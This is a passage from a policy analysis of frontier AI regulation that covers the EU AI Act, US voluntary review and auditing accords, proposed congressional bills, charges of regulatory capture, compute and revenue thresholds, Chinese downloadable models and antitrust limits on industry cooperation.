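The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The code of practice turns these broad duties into detailed commitments for companies that choose to sign it.

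European law thus requires safeguards as well as disclosure, but a developer that finds little risk needs few safeguards. An honest finding of greater risk still costs more at first, but the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving the regulator misleading information. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, 3% is $900 million. If that came on top of the $400 million in the example, admitting would be cheaper whenever the chance of exposure exceeded about 12% (150 ÷ 1,300). Most of this effect would disappear if the regulator usually imposed much smaller fines.

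The code also requires outside evaluation. CSIS explains that a developer can go without an outside evaluator if its model is similar to an existing one that counts as safe enough, or if the developer cannot find suitable experts.

The first exception avoids wasting scarce experts' time on every minor update, but it also gives a developer with ambiguous results another reason to conclude that its model is nothing new. The developer then avoids both the cost of an evaluation and the scrutiny of outsiders who might show that it was wrong. If each release could qualify by resembling the one before it, a series of small improvements might produce a model very different from any that an outsider had tested. Regulators could prevent this by allowing comparisons only with models that an outsider had evaluated. The second exception may be easy to use while qualified evaluators are scarce.

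### Voluntary federal measures

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 invites developers to let the government review advanced models for up to 30 days before release, mainly for cybersecurity dangers. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. The law firm HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the arrangement is, because the export order against Anthropic ten days later showed what the government could do to a company at short notice. But Anthropic received that order even though it had given officials a preview of its model. A developer could conclude either that declining review is risky or that agreeing to it offers little protection.

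CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. These agreements give the government evidence about several competing models, which it would need to treat equivalent ones alike. But the agreements are voluntary, and a developer with something to hide could decline to sign the next one.

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and conduct, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any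 problems. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

The companies agreed on dates in December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, give these deadlines for SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic:

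| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Each company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The auditor assesses whether the controls work but cannot decide that a model has crossed a capability threshold, and it reports to the company's own board. Directors might act on a worrying report, but it would not oblige a competitor to do anything. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, are not among the six companies.

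Still, the accord gives several competitors similar auditing arrangements at the same time, so none bears that burden alone. It also acknowledges that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

### What Congress might pass

*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September. These bills, including the FRONTIER Act, which would set national audit standards, will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. The Great American AI Act, discussed in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, is still a draft, as is the bill Anthropic circulated in October, which would require the Commerce Department to persuade a court before blocking a model.

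Amodei's November plan would give the government more power than that draft. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five parts:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, or even internal training, through a defined administrative process.
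- Evaluators would work inside every frontier company with roughly the same access as employees.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. One version is a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to build its successors.
- The law would also moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

The second part comes closest to solving the problem that developers are penalized for admitting dangerous capabilities. If outsiders test every comparable model and the same consequences follow for each, a developer cannot keep its customers by denying what its model can do. A defined process would also make government action more predictable, which might reduce G.

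The waiting period could again give developers a reason to understate their models' capabilities. It would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", and if developers decided which models met that description, a company could avoid the wait by describing a large advance as a small one. The outside testers would therefore have to make that judgment as well as test the models.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has called AI a top priority. The president can still veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Of the two academics Stanton quotes, Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects a veto and thinks a bipartisan law is possible but unlikely, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of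 inaction and may cooperate. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the threat of a veto favours a light-touch law.

A light federal law might leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. The administration wants Congress to override state laws it considers burdensome, and in December 2025 it ordered the creation of a task force to challenge such laws in court. If Congress adopted disclosure rules like California's and overrode the Illinois statute, every developer would face the same rules, but the only state requirement for outside evaluation would disappear.

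### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who shaped the administration's hands-off approach to AI, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry turns regulation to its own advantage, often by burdening smaller competitors. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

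Sacks had objected more specifically to the scope of the October draft. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". But the draft classed models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems, and he predicted that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

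The arithmetic partly supports him. Safeguards that cost $40 million a year would take 8% of the revenue of a company with $500 million in annual sales, but about 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. More companies also cross a fixed computing threshold as computing gets cheaper. A startup that triples its computing power every year would go from 10^24 operations to 10^25 in about two years.

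This is an argument for defining more carefully which developers the rules cover. Anthropic's June framework combined the same computing threshold with a minimum level of AI revenue or research spending, which would exempt most startups. Sacks's own condition is similar to this one.

Sacks also rejects the idea that Anthropic needs a law. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks told him to "go ahead" (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, also said that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility. Amodei replies that even if Anthropic and most of its competitors behaved safely, "the defection of one company" could endanger the public. The cost inequality supports his argument, because a company that restrains itself alone bears all of L.

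Anthropic has accepted some of the proposed limits before any law requires them. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on future models, and it has delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. A company interested only in burdening others would have little reason to accept these limits. But a market leader can absorb such delays more easily than its challengers can, and 14 days is only about 15% of the three months between recent releases. Lawmakers can set Anthropic's motives aside and ask whether a particular rule would cost a small company more than the danger of its models justifies.

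### Companies below the size limits

A size threshold can also miss large developers. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. About fifteen more fell between 10^25 and 10^26. By that count, California's 10^26 threshold missed every Claude and Gemini model. Outsiders must estimate these figures because developers rarely publish them, but if the count is roughly right, the law's main duties do not apply to some of the companies whose admissions matter most.

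As training methods improve, more models with dangerous capabilities will fall below a fixed compute threshold. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about two years. The European AI Office can designate a model below its threshold as posing a systemic risk. California considered but dropped a slower process, in which the attorney general would have reported the danger to legislators and waited for them to act.

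The revenue limit caps how much business one exempt company can take, because a company loses the exemption once its annual sales reach $500 million. The limit is well above the $60 million assumed for L, though less than 1% of Anthropic's annual sales at the third-quarter rate. Several exempt companies could together take much more. California also uses sales from the previous calendar year, so a company that grew past the limit in February would stay exempt until the following January. Lawmakers could close that gap by using sales from the latest two quarters instead.

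### Chinese developers and downloadable models

American states have little power over a developer in China that has no staff or assets in the United States. If the developer publishes its model's weights, an American company can run the model on its own computers. The California and New York laws place duties on the developer, so a company that only runs the model has none under them. The vetoed California bill would also have made operators of large computing clusters check who their customers were.

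Legislators have tried other ways to cover these models. New York's original bill covered distilled models, which developers train on the answers of a stronger model, if the training cost at least $5 million. The provision followed the release of DeepSeek-R1, a powerful Chinese model that reportedly cost $6 million, but the final law left it out. A Michigan bill would cover any model that cost more than $5 million if its developer had spent over $100 million on such models in the past year. However, a lower threshold does not help a state enforce its law in China.

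The best downloadable models are Chinese and some months behind the American frontier. Whether that gap is wide enough to protect an honest developer's sales depends on how much its customers dislike the safeguards. Suppose a model becomes 5% more useful every month, and filters take away a fixed share of its usefulness to a particular customer. If f is that share and g is the rival's lag in months, the customer prefers the filtered model as long as

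(1 − f) × 1.05^g > 1

| Invented customer | Usefulness lost to filters | Lag needed to keep the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer whom filters rarely interrupt | 2% | About 12 days |
| Security team with frequent interruptions | 20% | 4.6 months |
| Biologist whose main questions the filters block | 90% | 47 months |
| Biologist with vetted access | 5% | About 1 month |

If Chinese developers were a few months behind, exempting them would matter little for the programmer but a lot for the biologist. Giving the biologist vetted access would reduce L more than narrowing the exemption could. These results depend on how much customers value progress. If usefulness grew by only 2% a month, the rival would have to be more than 11 months behind for the developer to keep the security team as a customer. The lag would also have to be longer if the rival charged less.

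Part of this competition exists even without dangerous capabilities. A customer who dislikes filters can use a weaker model from the same developer, as Anthropic's customers do when a filter diverts their questions from Fable 5. A lagging rival takes business only if its model is better or cheaper than that weaker model.

If a Chinese developer is six months behind American developers and publishes its weights without safeguards, American filters protect the public from a given capability for about six months. After that, American developers could argue that their own safeguards no longer make much difference.

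Rules on the pace of development would shrink American developers' lead over competitors not bound by them. If American developers had to progress at half speed, a competitor six months behind that kept its pace would catch up in a year, or perhaps later if it had relied on copying the leaders. Stanton reports that Amodei would combine domestic rules with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on Chinese access to remote data centres, stronger security and a crackdown on distillation. These measures might preserve the lead, but they would not make a Chinese developer report its threshold findings more honestly.

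An agreement between governments could bring every developer under common rules if each government could verify the other's compliance. Amodei welcomes a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would help governments respond to an accident, but it is much easier to agree on than inspections of each other's laboratories.

### When cooperation breaks competition law

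Without a statute, American developers could try to agree on common safeguards or delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

The main obstacle is the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If five competitors agreed to hold back their next models for three months, customers would have fewer products to choose from, and a court might treat the delay much like an agreement to limit output. Companies that lose such a case can owe three times the damage they caused, and the worst violations are crimes.

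Under antitrust law, an agreement to limit competition is hard to defend on the ground that it protects the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competing on price would lead to dangerous construction. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who agreed to delay releases because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

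Sharing a filter or a testing method is less risky, since it can improve products without limiting what anyone sells. Courts usually weigh the benefits of such cooperation against the harm to competition. The risk grows if companies also exchange release dates or prices, or agree that nobody will offer a less restricted model. Developers can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but a favourable answer does not stop customers or competitors from suing.

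A company can lawfully choose to match a rival's safeguards if the two have not agreed to act together. Anthropic's published commitments to respond to what its competitors do take roughly this form. But the more precisely companies tell one another how they will respond, the more their statements may look like an agreement.

Congress could create an antitrust exemption. Saunders reported in September that Congress had already written the bill the companies asked for, while House leaders were scheduling a vote on who pays for data centres' electricity connections. Opponents think an exemption would let developers collude. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) includes a demand that developers stop pretending they need the law suspended "so you can form a cartel".

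A narrow exemption could address much of that objection. It might cover shared safeguards, test results and warnings, bar discussion of prices and customers, and require an agency to approve and supervise any joint delay. It should also expire unless Congress renews it, because the developers it covers could later use it to protect themselves from a competitor with a better model.

But an exemption only allows companies to cooperate. If four of five frontier developers agreed to install the same safeguards, the fifth could refuse and sell to the others' dissatisfied customers, and the four would still bear much of L. A statute requiring the safeguards would bind the fifth as well. It would also remove most of the competition-law problem, because the companies would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with one another.
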